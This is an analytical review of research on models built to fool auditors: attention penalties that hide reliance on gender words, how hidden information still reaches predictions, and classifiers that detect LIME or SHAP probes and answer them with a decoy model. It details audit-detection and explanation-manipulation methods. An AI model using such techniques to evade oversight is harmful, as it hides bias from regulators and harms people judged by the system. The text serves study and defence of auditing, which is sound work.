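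Keeping one in ten of the female surgeons and one in ten of the male physicians leaves about 131 female surgeons and 1,349 male physicians. After this sampling, 98% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the physicians are women. The rule "men are surgeons, women are physicians" is then right for 93% of the people, while always answering "physician" is right for 65%. These figures are approximate for Pruthi and colleagues' own data, a somewhat larger set in which Habacker and colleagues found a 68–32 split between the classes. The bias in this experiment therefore comes largely from the sampling. The experiment can still test whether attention can hide a bias, but its results don't measure how biased an ordinary occupation classifier would be.

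The second task is to identify the gender of the person in a Wikipedia biography. Pruthi and colleagues labelled each text by its pronouns and discarded texts with no gender pronouns or with both male and female ones. The pronouns, which are the impermissible tokens, therefore fully determine the label.

The third task is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Each review sentence is followed by a distractor, the opening sentence of a randomly chosen Wikipedia page. Every word of the review sentence is impermissible. The distractor is unrelated to the review, so a model that ignored the review could only guess.

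The last task uses about 41,000 recommendation letters for applicants to graduate programs, and the model predicts whether the applicant was accepted. The letters end with the rank and percentile the recommender gave the student. These are the impermissible tokens, and they make up 1.6% of the text.

### Results for the classifiers

On each task, Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT and two smaller models. One of the smaller models applies attention directly to single-word vectors, and the other is a BiLSTM, which reads text in both directions. For BERT, this table gives the attention mass averaged over heads. All manipulated models in the table used λ = 0.1.

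| Task and model | Accuracy without impermissible tokens | Base model: accuracy | Base model: attention mass | Manipulated model: accuracy | Manipulated model: attention mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, single-word | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| Surgeon, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Surgeon, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender, single-word | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 3.4% |
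| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | below 0.000001% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| Reviews, single-word | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 67.9% | 36.4% |
| Reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| Reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | below 0.01% |
| Letters, single-word | 74.2% | 77.5% | 2.3% | 76.8% | 0.5% |
| Letters, BiLSTM | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 76.9% | 3.9% |
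| Letters, BERT | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 76.2% | below 0.1% |

The BiLSTM for the surgeon task is the clearest example of what should worry an auditor. After ordinary training, the model put half of its attention on the few gender words in the text. Training with the penalty cut their share to 0.08% without changing the accuracy, so a heatmap of the manipulated model's attention would give no hint of gender.

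The penalty was much less successful on the film reviews. The BiLSTM's attention to the review almost disappeared, but its accuracy dropped from 76.9% to 60.6%. The single-word model kept most of its accuracy at λ = 0.1 only because it also kept most of its attention on the review. At λ = 1, its attention mass on the review was 8.7% and its accuracy was 48.4%, no better than guessing.

Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the two smaller models had too few parameters to predict accurately while giving little attention to the listed words. That may not be the reason, since accuracy still fell when Habacker and colleagues made the word vectors up to four times as long. They suggest that the task is hard because every useful word is on the list, so the model has no permitted word to use instead. This can't be the whole explanation either, because BERT kept its accuracy with the same list. BERT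 is a much stronger model, but it also had eleven layers to which the penalty did not apply.

The BiLSTM for the letters looks like another exception, although Pruthi and colleagues describe the film reviews as the only one. At λ = 0.1 it kept its accuracy, but the attention mass only fell from 4.9% to 3.9%. At λ = 1 the attention mass fell below 0.01%, but the accuracy was 74.2%, slightly less than the 74.7% of a BiLSTM trained without the ranks and percentiles. Neither version is good evidence that a model can use these features while giving them little attention. The single-word model did better, with 76.9% accuracy and an attention mass of 0.1% at λ = 1.

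### Copying, reversing and translating

Earlier studies of attention as an explanation had looked only at classifiers, so Pruthi and colleagues also tested models that produce a sequence of words. These models compute new attention weights over the input for each output word. People often read these weights as showing which input word the model is translating.

Three of the tasks use random sequences of up to 32 tokens, which the model has to copy, reverse or rewrite with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped. Exactly one input token determines each correct output token, and the penalty applies to the attention that input token receives. Ordinary models gave it between 94% and 99% of their attention. Models trained with λ = 1 gave it at most 0.03%, but still got 99.8% of the tokens right when reversing sequences or swapping pairs.

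Copying was less reliable, with an average accuracy of 92.9% over five runs. The standard deviation was 10.5 percentage points in the raw results that Habacker and colleagues obtained, so a single bad run may have lowered the average. At λ = 0.1 the accuracy was 100%, but the attention mass was still 27.3%.

The fourth task is to translate short image descriptions from English into German. The right alignment is not known here, so an automatic tool matched the German words with their English counterparts. Pruthi and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a reference translation:

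| Attention | BLEU | Attention mass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Manipulated, λ = 0.1 | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Manipulated, λ = 1 | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Uniform | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| None | 14.9 | 0% |

Reducing the attention mass to 7.0%, a third of its original value, lowered BLEU by only 0.7, which is less than the usual variation between runs. But 7.0% is still more than the matched words would get if all words had equal weights, so this model's attention was not very misleading. Reducing the attention mass to 1.1% lowered BLEU by a noticeable 3.8.

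Even so, the strongly manipulated model translated better than the models with uniform attention or none. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that attention helps a model learn in ways beyond matching input words to output words.

### Equal accuracy and equal predictions

Pruthi and colleagues kept the models' accuracy about the same, though individual predictions could still change. They saved a version of each model after every pass through the training data. Among the versions whose accuracy on a separate development set was within 2% of the original, they chose the one with the lowest attention mass. (No version of the BiLSTM for film reviews can have come close to this accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose in that case.) A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor could select a model in the same way, so the selection doesn't make the threat less realistic.

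But two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. The base and manipulated BiLSTMs for the surgeon task each misclassified 3.6% of the 5,037 test biographies, so they could have disagreed on anywhere from none of them to 7.2%, or about 360, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. For the letters, both models were wrong more than a fifth of the time, so they could have disagreed on up to 46% of applicants. The accuracy figures show that the predictions were identical only for the gender task, where both BiLSTMs were right on every text.

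Pruthi and colleagues do not report how often the models agreed, but Wiegreffe and Pinter did measure how far their two models' outputs differed. Agreement matters if a company has already used a model and wants to replace it with a cleaner-looking one, because changed decisions could reveal the replacement. It matters less for a new model, which only has to be accurate.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on small groups. After the downsampling, female surgeons are about 0.6% of the data, or some 30 people in the test set. A model could misclassify all of them and lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. A regulator would probably ask about these people, but the published results don't break the errors down by gender.

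### How well the accuracy gap shows reliance

Pruthi and colleagues inferred the manipulated model's reliance on gender words from the accuracy gap between it and a model trained without those words. They did not change the gender words in a biography and check whether the manipulated model's answer changed. Their inference assumes that the model trained without the words is about as good as any model could be without them, and how safe this assumption is depends on the task.

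The assumption holds by construction for the film reviews. A random sentence from Wikipedia contains no information about the review, so a model that ignored the review could not do better than chance. BERT's accuracy of 90.9% therefore proves that it used the review. The BiLSTM's 60.6% is also well above chance, so even though the manipulation failed, the model still used words that received only 0.04% of its attention. The tasks with random sequences are just as conclusive, because the other input tokens contain no information about the right output.

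On the gender task, the best model without pronouns reached 72.8% accuracy. Much higher accuracy is probably possible without them, since biographies contain first names and words like "actress", and Habacker and colleagues got 82.3% from the same kind of model. But the manipulated BiLSTM was right every time, which would be very hard to explain if it had ignored the pronouns.

The gap for the surgeon task is only 3.1 percentage points for the BiLSTM, or about 156 biographies. That is far too large to be due to chance, since two such figures would rarely differ by more than one point on a test set of this size. The BiLSTM also scored 1.4 points higher than the 95.0% BERT reached without gender words, so the gap was not just due to the BiLSTM making poor use of the remaining text.

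The manipulated model may instead have relied on other signs of gender, but first names alone cannot explain the gap. Habacker and colleagues point out that the list did not include names such as "Mark". However, the models trained without gender words could use those names too, and they reached only 93.3%.

Pruthi and colleagues call the models "heavily biased against gender minorities", but their evidence does not show how strongly the models relied on gender words. By the approximate counts above, female surgeons and male physicians make up 6.7% of the data. A model that looked only at gender would misclassify all of them, but the BiLSTM misclassified only 3.6% of all biographies. Even if every error concerned one of these people, it classified almost half of them correctly. The gender words clearly influenced some predictions, but finding out how many would require a test that swapped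 those words.

The evidence from the letters is weaker. The ranks and percentiles improved the smaller models by about three points on 4,094 test letters, where a difference of nearly two points could arise by chance. BERT's gap was larger, with 76.2% for the manipulated model against 68.2% for a BERT trained without these features, but a model can score higher than 68.2% from the letters alone, since the BiLSTM reached 74.7% without the features. Nobody outside the project has been able to check these results, because Pruthi and colleagues withheld the letters for privacy reasons.

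The translation experiments did not include a model trained with the matched words removed, so there is no accuracy gap to examine. The BLEU scores show that a model can still translate with little attention on the matched words. But a model can often predict a word from the rest of the sentence, so the scores do not measure how much each output word depended on its match.

### The human study

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the attention weights would mislead people. They showed three graduate students, who did not know about the research, biographies with the BiLSTMs' predictions and with each word shaded according to its attention weight. The students saw a set of 50 examples from each of three models: the base model, a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and one trained with the new penalty. The order of the sets varied between students. All three models were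 about 96% accurate.

After each example, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
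| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

Both manipulations removed all the students' suspicions about gender, but the students trusted only the explanations produced with the penalty. Wiegreffe and Pinter's method usually put all the attention on a single uninformative word, and all three students gave it the lowest possible score. The penalty left the attention on words like "medicine", which seem like reasonable grounds for a prediction. The main advantage of moving attention off a few chosen words, instead of moving it as far as possible, is that the explanation stays plausible, as it must to mislead an auditor.

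The trust scores are averages of three answers, so the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student. This is too little to show whether people trust the manipulated explanations less than the originals. The contrast with 1.00 is more convincing, though it also rests on three people. Habacker and colleagues did not repeat the study because they considered the sample too small to be worthwhile.

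The drop from 66% to 0%, or from 99 of 150 answers to none, is large, but the 150 answers are not independent judgments. The students agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People rarely agree this closely about bias. In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022), three crowd workers judged whether predictions on the same kind of biographies were biased, seeing only the text and the predicted occupation, and their kappa was 0.43. The students probably answered "yes" whenever a gender word was visibly highlighted and "no" otherwise.

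The instructions encouraged students to rely on the highlighting by describing the highlighted words as those "thought to be responsible for a particular prediction", and the students had no way to test the model themselves. The negative answer on the form was "No, I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction." That answer was reasonable given the highlighting, and a student could choose it without being convinced that gender played no role. The study therefore supports the claim that people who have only a heatmap will not discover a bias that the heatmap leaves out. It does not show how a professional auditor with other evidence would judge the same model.

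One example suggests that highlighting can override other clues. All three models predicted "physician" for "Ms. X practices medicine and specializes in urological surgery". No student suspected that gender played a role in any example from the manipulated models, although a reader might well wonder whether "Ms." was the reason the models did not classify a specialist in surgery as a surgeon.

A larger experiment provides better evidence that highlighted words affect people's judgment of fairness. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked participants to decide, with AI recommendations, whether biographies belonged to professors or teachers. They built one model that used gendered words and another that used words relevant to the job, and selected cases where both gave the same recommendations. They used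 LIME to choose which words to highlight. Neither model was deceptive, but an auditor would face a similar comparison, since the recommendations were the same and only the explanations differed.

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* found that participants considered the recommendations significantly less fair when they saw gendered words highlighted, and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override them. This effect is much smaller than a drop from 66% to 0%, though overriding a recommendation is a bigger step than voicing a suspicion. The extra overrides were no more accurate than the others. When only job-related words were highlighted, participants tended to go along with the stereotype, for example by classifying men as professors even when they were teachers.

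## How information reaches the prediction when attention is low

A manipulated model can give a pronoun almost no attention and still base its answer on it, because the attention weight only partly determines what reaches the final layer. Pruthi and colleagues found that how their models kept using the pronoun despite the penalty depended on the network's design. Networks that process the whole sentence copy the pronoun's information into the vectors of nearby words, while networks that can't do this make the pronoun's own vector larger.

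### Copying information to neighbouring words

Each half of a BiLSTM is a recurrent network that computes a vector for each word from that word and the vector it computed just before. Information about a pronoun therefore spreads to the vectors for the words on both sides of it before the attention layer assigns any weights.

Suppose the forward network uses one number to represent gender. It sets the number to −1 at "she" and to 1 at "he", and multiplies it by 0.9 at every other word. In "She practices medicine", the three positions then hold −1, −0.9 and −0.81. With attention weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is −0.855, which is nearly as strong a signal as the pronoun's, and the penalty is zero. A real LSTM learns how much to keep at each step. It doesn't have to keep the information for long, because about one token in thirteen was a pronoun in the gender identification task.

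Pruthi and colleagues used this task to test for copying. They took trained manipulated models, set the attention weights on all pronouns to exactly zero, and had the models classify the biographies again. This removes the pronouns' own vectors from the average. The BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time. The single-word model, which cannot pass information between words, fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

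The BiLSTM's vectors at the other words must have contained information about the pronouns. Other clues in the biographies cannot explain its result, since a BiLSTM trained without pronouns reached only 63.3%. Setting the attention weights on the pronouns to zero hardly changed this model, because they already totaled less than 0.000001%. Larger vectors could not have made up for weights that small, because every number in an LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1.

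The test is more informative about the single-word model, which scored 50%. The same design reached 66.8% when Pruthi and colleagues trained it without pronouns, so the manipulated model seems to have learned little of use from the other words. Nearly all its information about a person's gender came through the small share of attention on the pronouns, which was 3.4% with the weaker penalty and 0.8% with the stronger one.

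Removing all attention to the pronouns barely affects the BiLSTM's accuracy, so an auditor who ran only this test could easily conclude, wrongly, that the pronouns don't matter. Swapping the pronouns in the text would avoid this mistake, because it changes them before the recurrent network reads them.

### Making the pronoun's vector larger

In the single-word model, the score that decides between the two classes is, apart from a constant,

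s = Σ αᵢ(w·hᵢ),

where w is the list of weights in the final layer. The product w·hᵢ is the score that word i would get on its own, which Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call the polarity score. The attention score comes from a different product, uᵢ = q·hᵢ, where q is another trained list of numbers called the query. A word's vector can therefore have a low attention score and a very large polarity score.

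Take vectors of three numbers, with q = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0). The attention layer then reads only the first number and the final layer only the second. Let "practices" and "medicine" both have the vector (0, 0, 2), so that neither affects the prediction. "She" can make the same contribution in two ways:

| Model | Vector of "She" | Attention weight | Polarity score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
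| Ordinary | (0.69, −2, 0) | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Manipulated | (−3.90, −100, 0) | 0.01 | −100 | −1 |

In the second model, the attention weight is fifty times smaller and the polarity score is fifty times larger, so the prediction is the same.

In a real network, q and w will not be exactly perpendicular, but a similar change to the vector is still possible. Remove from w the part that lies along q, which leaves

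w′ = w − (q·w / q·q) q.

Since q·w′ = 0, adding t times w′ to the pronoun's vector leaves its attention score unchanged but changes the polarity score by t times the squared length of w′. This works unless w is an exact multiple of q, which is extremely unlikely when each vector has 128 numbers, as in Pruthi and colleagues' model.

Pruthi and colleagues measured the length of the pronouns' vectors during training. It increased in the single-word model but not in the BiLSTM, which did not need longer vectors. They describe the increase only as considerable. The pronouns' contribution would have stayed exactly the same only if their polarity scores had grown about 29-fold with the weaker penalty, which cut the attention mass from 99.2% to 3.4%, and about 124-fold with the stronger one.

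The growth may have been much smaller, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the total. If the other words contribute nothing, a contribution of −0.02 from "She" gives the same answer as −1, with less confidence. An increase in length also doesn't show that the vectors grew in the direction the final layer uses. The drop to 50% is better evidence for that, since it shows that the pronouns' vectors determined the predictions despite their low weights.

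Sun and Lu found that models can rely on polarity scores instead of differences in attention after ordinary training too. They divided all attention scores by a constant, which they varied. With a constant of 10, words typical of positive or negative film reviews generally got higher attention scores than neutral words. With a constant of 100, all attention scores were close to zero, and positive words scored lower than neutral ones. Accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%, because the words' polarity scores had become large enough to classify the reviews with nearly equal attention weights.

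### Solutions that vary with the random seed

Pruthi and colleagues found more variety in the models that produce sequences, in which an encoder reads the input in both directions and a decoder then generates the output. For the copying, reversing and pair-swapping tasks, they compared manipulated models that differed only in their random seed.

Some models put their attention one or two positions away from the correct token. A model copying a sequence might attend to the sixth position when writing the fifth token, because the encoder has already copied the fifth token into the sixth vector. The BiLSTM classifier mixes information between positions in the same way. Someone reading the attention weights would think the model relies on a token unrelated to the output.

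Other models put all their attention on the first position at every step. The backward half of the encoder reads this position last, so the vector there can summarize the whole sequence. The encoder's hidden state has 512 numbers, which is enough to store the about 319 bits in a sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. The attention weights of such a model don't show which input token determined which output token.

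Some information also bypasses attention completely. Habacker and colleagues write that the decoder starts from a vector computed from the encoder's final state. This helps explain why models without any attention still got 84.1% of the tokens right when reversing sequences and 96.4% when swapping pairs, though models trained with the strong penalty got 99.8%. In preliminary experiments, Pruthi and colleagues switched off the attention in manipulated models and found a few that still did better than the models without attention.

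The published maps don't show how often each solution occurs, but Habacker and colleagues' results from the original experiments show that the seed can matter a lot when the penalty is weak. At λ = 0.1, the attention mass in the pair-swapping task averaged 24.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 22.6 percentage points. At λ = 1, it averaged 0.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points. Two models trained with the same code may carry the same information in different places, so an auditor can't rely on a single pattern.

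### What BERT could read in its earlier layers

In an ordinary BERT, every layer mixes information between words, so "medicine" could pick up the gender of a preceding "She" in the first layer. Pruthi and colleagues prevented this by blocking attention between gender words and other words. They also stopped every word from attending to the classification token, a special token at the start of the text, because it would otherwise have passed information between the two groups.

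This leaves the classification token as the only place where the two kinds of information can combine. The penalty covered this token's attention only in the last layer. The experiment would have been a severe test if the penalty had covered every layer. Pruthi and colleagues don't state this restriction in their paper, and Habacker and colleagues at first assumed that the penalty covered all layers.

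In the first eleven layers, nothing discouraged the classification token from attending to "She". Information from the pronoun would have stayed in the token's vector, because each layer adds the output of its attention heads to that vector instead of replacing it. By the last layer, the vector can already contain the person's gender, so the token does not need to attend to the pronoun again.

This is very probably what happened, although neither paper reports the attention in the earlier layers. The alternative is that the gender words had much larger vectors in the last layer. For the surgeon task, their average attention mass there fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, so the vectors would have had to grow about 1,400 times to compensate fully. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured such vectors in an ordinary BERT in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). In the head where their lengths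 varied most, the longest was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Training with the penalty could increase this range, but is very unlikely to increase it a hundredfold.

The BERT results therefore show that an auditor can't trust the attention in the last layer, but not that a developer could hide gender words from someone who checks all 144 heads. Neither group tried to penalize every layer. If they had done so with the block between words in place, the main remaining way for gender information to reach the prediction would be larger vectors. But a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor would have no reason to include the block, and without it the classification token could get the gender from "medicine".

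### Weighting attention by the size of the vectors

One reply to these experiments is that auditors should use a better measure than the raw attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues propose one that takes the vectors' size into account. They write the output of an attention head as

y = Σ αᵢf(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the vector that enters the head at token i and f(xᵢ) is the same vector after the head has transformed it. They then measure the length of the whole term, ‖αᵢf(xᵢ)‖. A large weight on a very short vector counts for little, and a small weight on a very long one can count for a lot.

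BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator token, which only marks where a passage ends, and other researchers had found that changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that the separator's vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the token contributed little despite its large weights. In a German-to-English translation model, their measure, which accounts for vector length as well as weight, matched words better than the weights alone did. The best layer's error rate was 25.0% with the measure and 29.8% with the weights.

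The measure makes a pronoun with a small weight and a large vector look more important than its weight alone suggests. In the toy example, "She" scores 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 in the manipulated model, and "practices" and "medicine" score 0.495 × 2 = 0.99 each. An auditor who had seen only the weight of 0.01 would now see "She" score about as high as the other words. The scores are still misleading, because the other two words have no effect on the prediction.

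The measure goes wrong here because it counts a vector's length in every direction, including those the final layer ignores. A developer could exploit this by setting the vectors of "practices" and "medicine" to (0, 0, 200). Those words would then score 99 each and "She" would make up only 0.5% of the total, although the prediction would be the same. An auditor with access to the single-word model's parameters can avoid the problem by calculating each word's contribution, αᵢ(w·hᵢ). The contributions are −1 for "She" and 0 for the others, and they add up to the model's score.

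The vector lengths might also be a warning sign. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT tends to give common words short vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. Pronouns are common words, so unusually long vectors for "he" and "she" would be worth investigating.

Neither the raw attention weight nor the weighted length identifies the original word when its information has moved to another word. In the BiLSTM, the vector at "practices" contains the gender, so both measures attribute it to "practices". In BERT, the weighted length would also miss the gender words if the auditor applied it only to the last layer.

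### Tracing attention through the layers

To find information that has moved between tokens, an auditor can combine the attention weights of all layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to do this. Both start by averaging the weights over the heads of each layer. They then replace the resulting table of weights W with

A = 0.5W + 0.5I,

where I stands for each token's own vector, which the layer carries forward. The method called attention rollout multiplies these tables across layers. This amounts to following every path from an input word to the final vector, multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results.

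In a two-layer example with the words "She" and "medicine", the classification token's attention weights in the first layer are 0.4 for "She", 0.4 for "medicine" and 0.2 for itself. After the adjustment, these become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In the second layer, the weights are 0, 0.8 and 0.2, which become 0, 0.4 and 0.6. If the words don't attend to each other, the only path from "She" goes through the classification token, so rollout gives "She" a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, even though its attention weight in the last layer is 0.

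The other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from the word to the final vector. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the result here is 0.2. The difference between the methods is greater in a deep model. If the classification token attends to "She" only in the first of twelve layers and never to itself afterwards, rollout halves the value eleven times, to about 0.0001, while flow still gives 0.2. Flow is therefore more likely to detect a model like the manipulated BERT. It also raises more false alarms, because it measures how much information could have passed through, even if a later layer discarded it.

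Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout and flow with raw attention on a small transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. For the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a model that classifies film reviews, they used gradients as the benchmark instead, and all three correlations were much lower, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

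Rollout and flow use only the attention weights, so both would miss the effect of a small weight on a very large vector. They also can't trace the copying in a BiLSTM, since the recurrent steps that move the information have no attention weights. Rollout is still used, but recent papers limit what they claim it measures. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its results as a description of the attention weights, not of how the model's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates how much a token contributes to the classification token, regardless of which class the model predicts. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from a large value for "She" whether the word favoured "surgeon" or "physician".

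Kobayashi and colleagues cite the experiments on deceptive attention, but neither they nor Abnar and Zuidema tested their measures on models trained to mislead. The formulas suggest that weighted lengths would reveal the single-word model's use of pronouns and that flow would reveal BERT's, but neither paper tests this. Pruthi and colleagues penalized only the raw weights when they trained the existing models, so even success on those models would not show how well the measures work against a developer who knows about them.

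## Classifiers that hide bias from LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can design a classifier to hide its bias from an audit that uses LIME or SHAP. Their classifiers decide real cases by race or gender alone, but the tools usually attribute the decisions to other features.

### The scenario

A company wants to use a biased classifier f for decisions about bail, parole or credit. It first has to give a regulator query access, which lets the regulator send records and see the outputs. The regulator runs LIME or SHAP and is unlikely to approve the classifier if race or gender turns out to affect its decisions. So the company wants a classifier that decides as f does about real people but looks harmless under either tool.

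Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such a setting adversarial because the party providing the explanation has no incentive to reveal how the system really works. They contrast it with cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model or a company building a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In their view, many papers on explanation tools tacitly assume cooperation, while the legal debate is mostly about adversarial cases.

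A company that knew which queries came from the regulator could answer those with a different model. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022), the company doesn't know when the audit takes place and has only the queries themselves to go by. Its classifier can still detect the audit if the regulator's queries look different from real records. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this trick to the scandal over Volkswagen cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted.

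### Recognising perturbed inputs

LIME and SHAP query the classifier on perturbed inputs, which are copies of a real record with some values altered. These copies usually look different from real records because neither tool accounts for how the values in a record depend on each other. Many of them describe people or places that could not exist.

LIME's copies are easier to spot than SHAP's. In the experiments, LIME drew its noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a column that is always 0 or 1 in real records almost never contained exactly 0 or 1 in the copies. Noise also breaks relationships between columns. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of census data, where the white, Asian and other shares of a population must add up to 1.

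Slack and colleagues compared real court records with LIME's copies using principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few that keep as much of the variation as possible. They combined the two sets of records and reduced them to two columns. The copies were still spread very differently from the real records.

SHAP's copies have fewer impossible values because the replacements come from background records, but the combinations can still be odd. In a dataset of house sizes and prices, for example, SHAP may keep the size of a large house but take a very low price from the background, as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out. When SHAP replaces only one or two values, however, the copy may look quite normal or even match a real record.

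### The scaffolded classifier

The company trains a detector to tell the two kinds of record apart. Slack and colleagues perturbed the real records in their training data in the same way as the tool they wanted to mislead. They labelled the originals as real and the copies as perturbed, except for copies that matched a real record. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines decision trees (here 100), to predict the label.

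The company also needs a harmless classifier ψ, which ignores the protected attribute and uses some other feature, here called the decoy. The scaffolded classifier e combines the parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x is a real record,
e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise.

The detector determines which line applies. A real defendant's record goes to f, while nearly all of LIME's altered copies of that record go to ψ, so LIME fits its linear model mostly to ψ's outputs. The company can choose any ψ, so it can largely choose the explanation too, without changing f or even knowing how f works.

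Slack and colleagues give the LIME coefficients for one defendant, whom f judged by race alone:

| Feature | Explanation of f | Explanation of the scaffolded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.42 | 0.0 |
| Decoy | 0.0 | 0.42 |
| Average of the other features | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A negative coefficient means that a higher value in the race column lowered the output. After the manipulation, race has no coefficient, and the decoy's coefficient is exactly the size that race's was before. This makes sense because f and ψ are the same kind of rule, each giving one of two answers depending on a single column.

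The coefficient is 0.42 instead of 1 because LIME fits a straight line to outputs that jump between 0 and 1. If the altered values are normally distributed around the jump with a standard deviation of 1, and LIME weights all copies equally, the best line has a slope of about 0.40. The decoy's 0.42 therefore looks like an ordinary LIME result, and a regulator could not tell from the explanation that a different classifier had decided the defendant's actual case.

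### Three datasets and a one-feature rule

Slack and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that researchers often use to study fairness:

| Dataset | Records | Protected attribute | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida | Race (51.4% African American) | One or two random columns |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | White share of the population (2.68% to 99.63%) | One or two random columns |
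| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender (69% men) | Loan rate as a percentage of income |

COMPAS is a risk assessment that courts in some US states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected the records. The three tasks are to predict whether a defendant is high or low risk, whether a community's violent crime is above the median, and whether a loan applicant is a good or bad customer.

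The biased classifier f was a fixed rule that used only the protected attribute. On COMPAS, it labelled every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. On German Credit, it used gender. This makes the experiment easy to judge, because a faithful explanation has to put all the weight on race or gender.

It also makes f unlike a classifier a company would sell. A real classifier might use race alongside dozens of legitimate features, and these experiments don't test that case. Hiding a subtler bias may well be easier, because the company could use the same classifier with race removed as ψ, and its predictions would seldom differ from f's.

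For the first two datasets, Slack and colleagues added columns of random zeros and ones to the records as decoys. With one decoy, ψ returned its value. With two, ψ returned 1 if their values differed and 0 if they were the same. The decoy for German Credit was already in the data.

### How often the protected attribute lost first place

Slack and colleagues built the classifiers on 90% of each dataset and explained the predictions for the remaining 10%, which is about 617 defendants, 199 communities and 100 loan applicants. For each record they ranked the features by the size of their contributions. When they explained f itself, the protected attribute came first. This table gives the share of records for which the scaffolded classifier moved it out of first place:

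| Tool and number of decoys | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two decoys | 67% | 71% | not tested |

When there were two decoys, LIME ranked them first and second for nearly every record in COMPAS and Communities and Crime. Race ranked third about as often as any other feature, so someone reading LIME's top three features would have had no reason to suspect that the classifier relied on race. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) again reported 100% for LIME on COMPAS, with one decoy and with two.

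The introduction to the 2020 paper claims that neither tool flagged the protected attribute as important for any test record, but the SHAP results contradict this. With one decoy on COMPAS, race still came first for 16% of defendants. A regulator who read ten randomly chosen explanations would have an 83% chance of seeing race in first place at least once, or 98% with two decoys. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja similarly say that a few explanations that escape the manipulation would be enough to raise the alarm.

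Another reason to be careful with the high percentages for COMPAS and Communities and Crime is that they count cases where a column of random numbers replaced race as the top feature. A regulator would surely ask why a random number decides who is high risk, so these explanations are unfaithful but not very plausible. German Credit is the more realistic test, since a lender has an obvious reason to look at loan payments relative to income. The method still worked there for 91 of 100 applicants with LIME and 85 with SHAP. Pruthi and colleagues showed their attention maps to people, but nobody did the same with these explanations.

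### Why SHAP was harder to mislead

Slack and colleagues think the results with two decoys are weaker because SHAP requires the features' contributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature stands out, SHAP spreads that difference over several.

For example, suppose a record has ten features and the detector is perfect, so ψ classifies every perturbed input and f classifies only the complete, real record. The defendant is African American, so f outputs 1. The only decoy is 1 in half of the background records, so the average prediction is 0.5. The ten contributions must therefore add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

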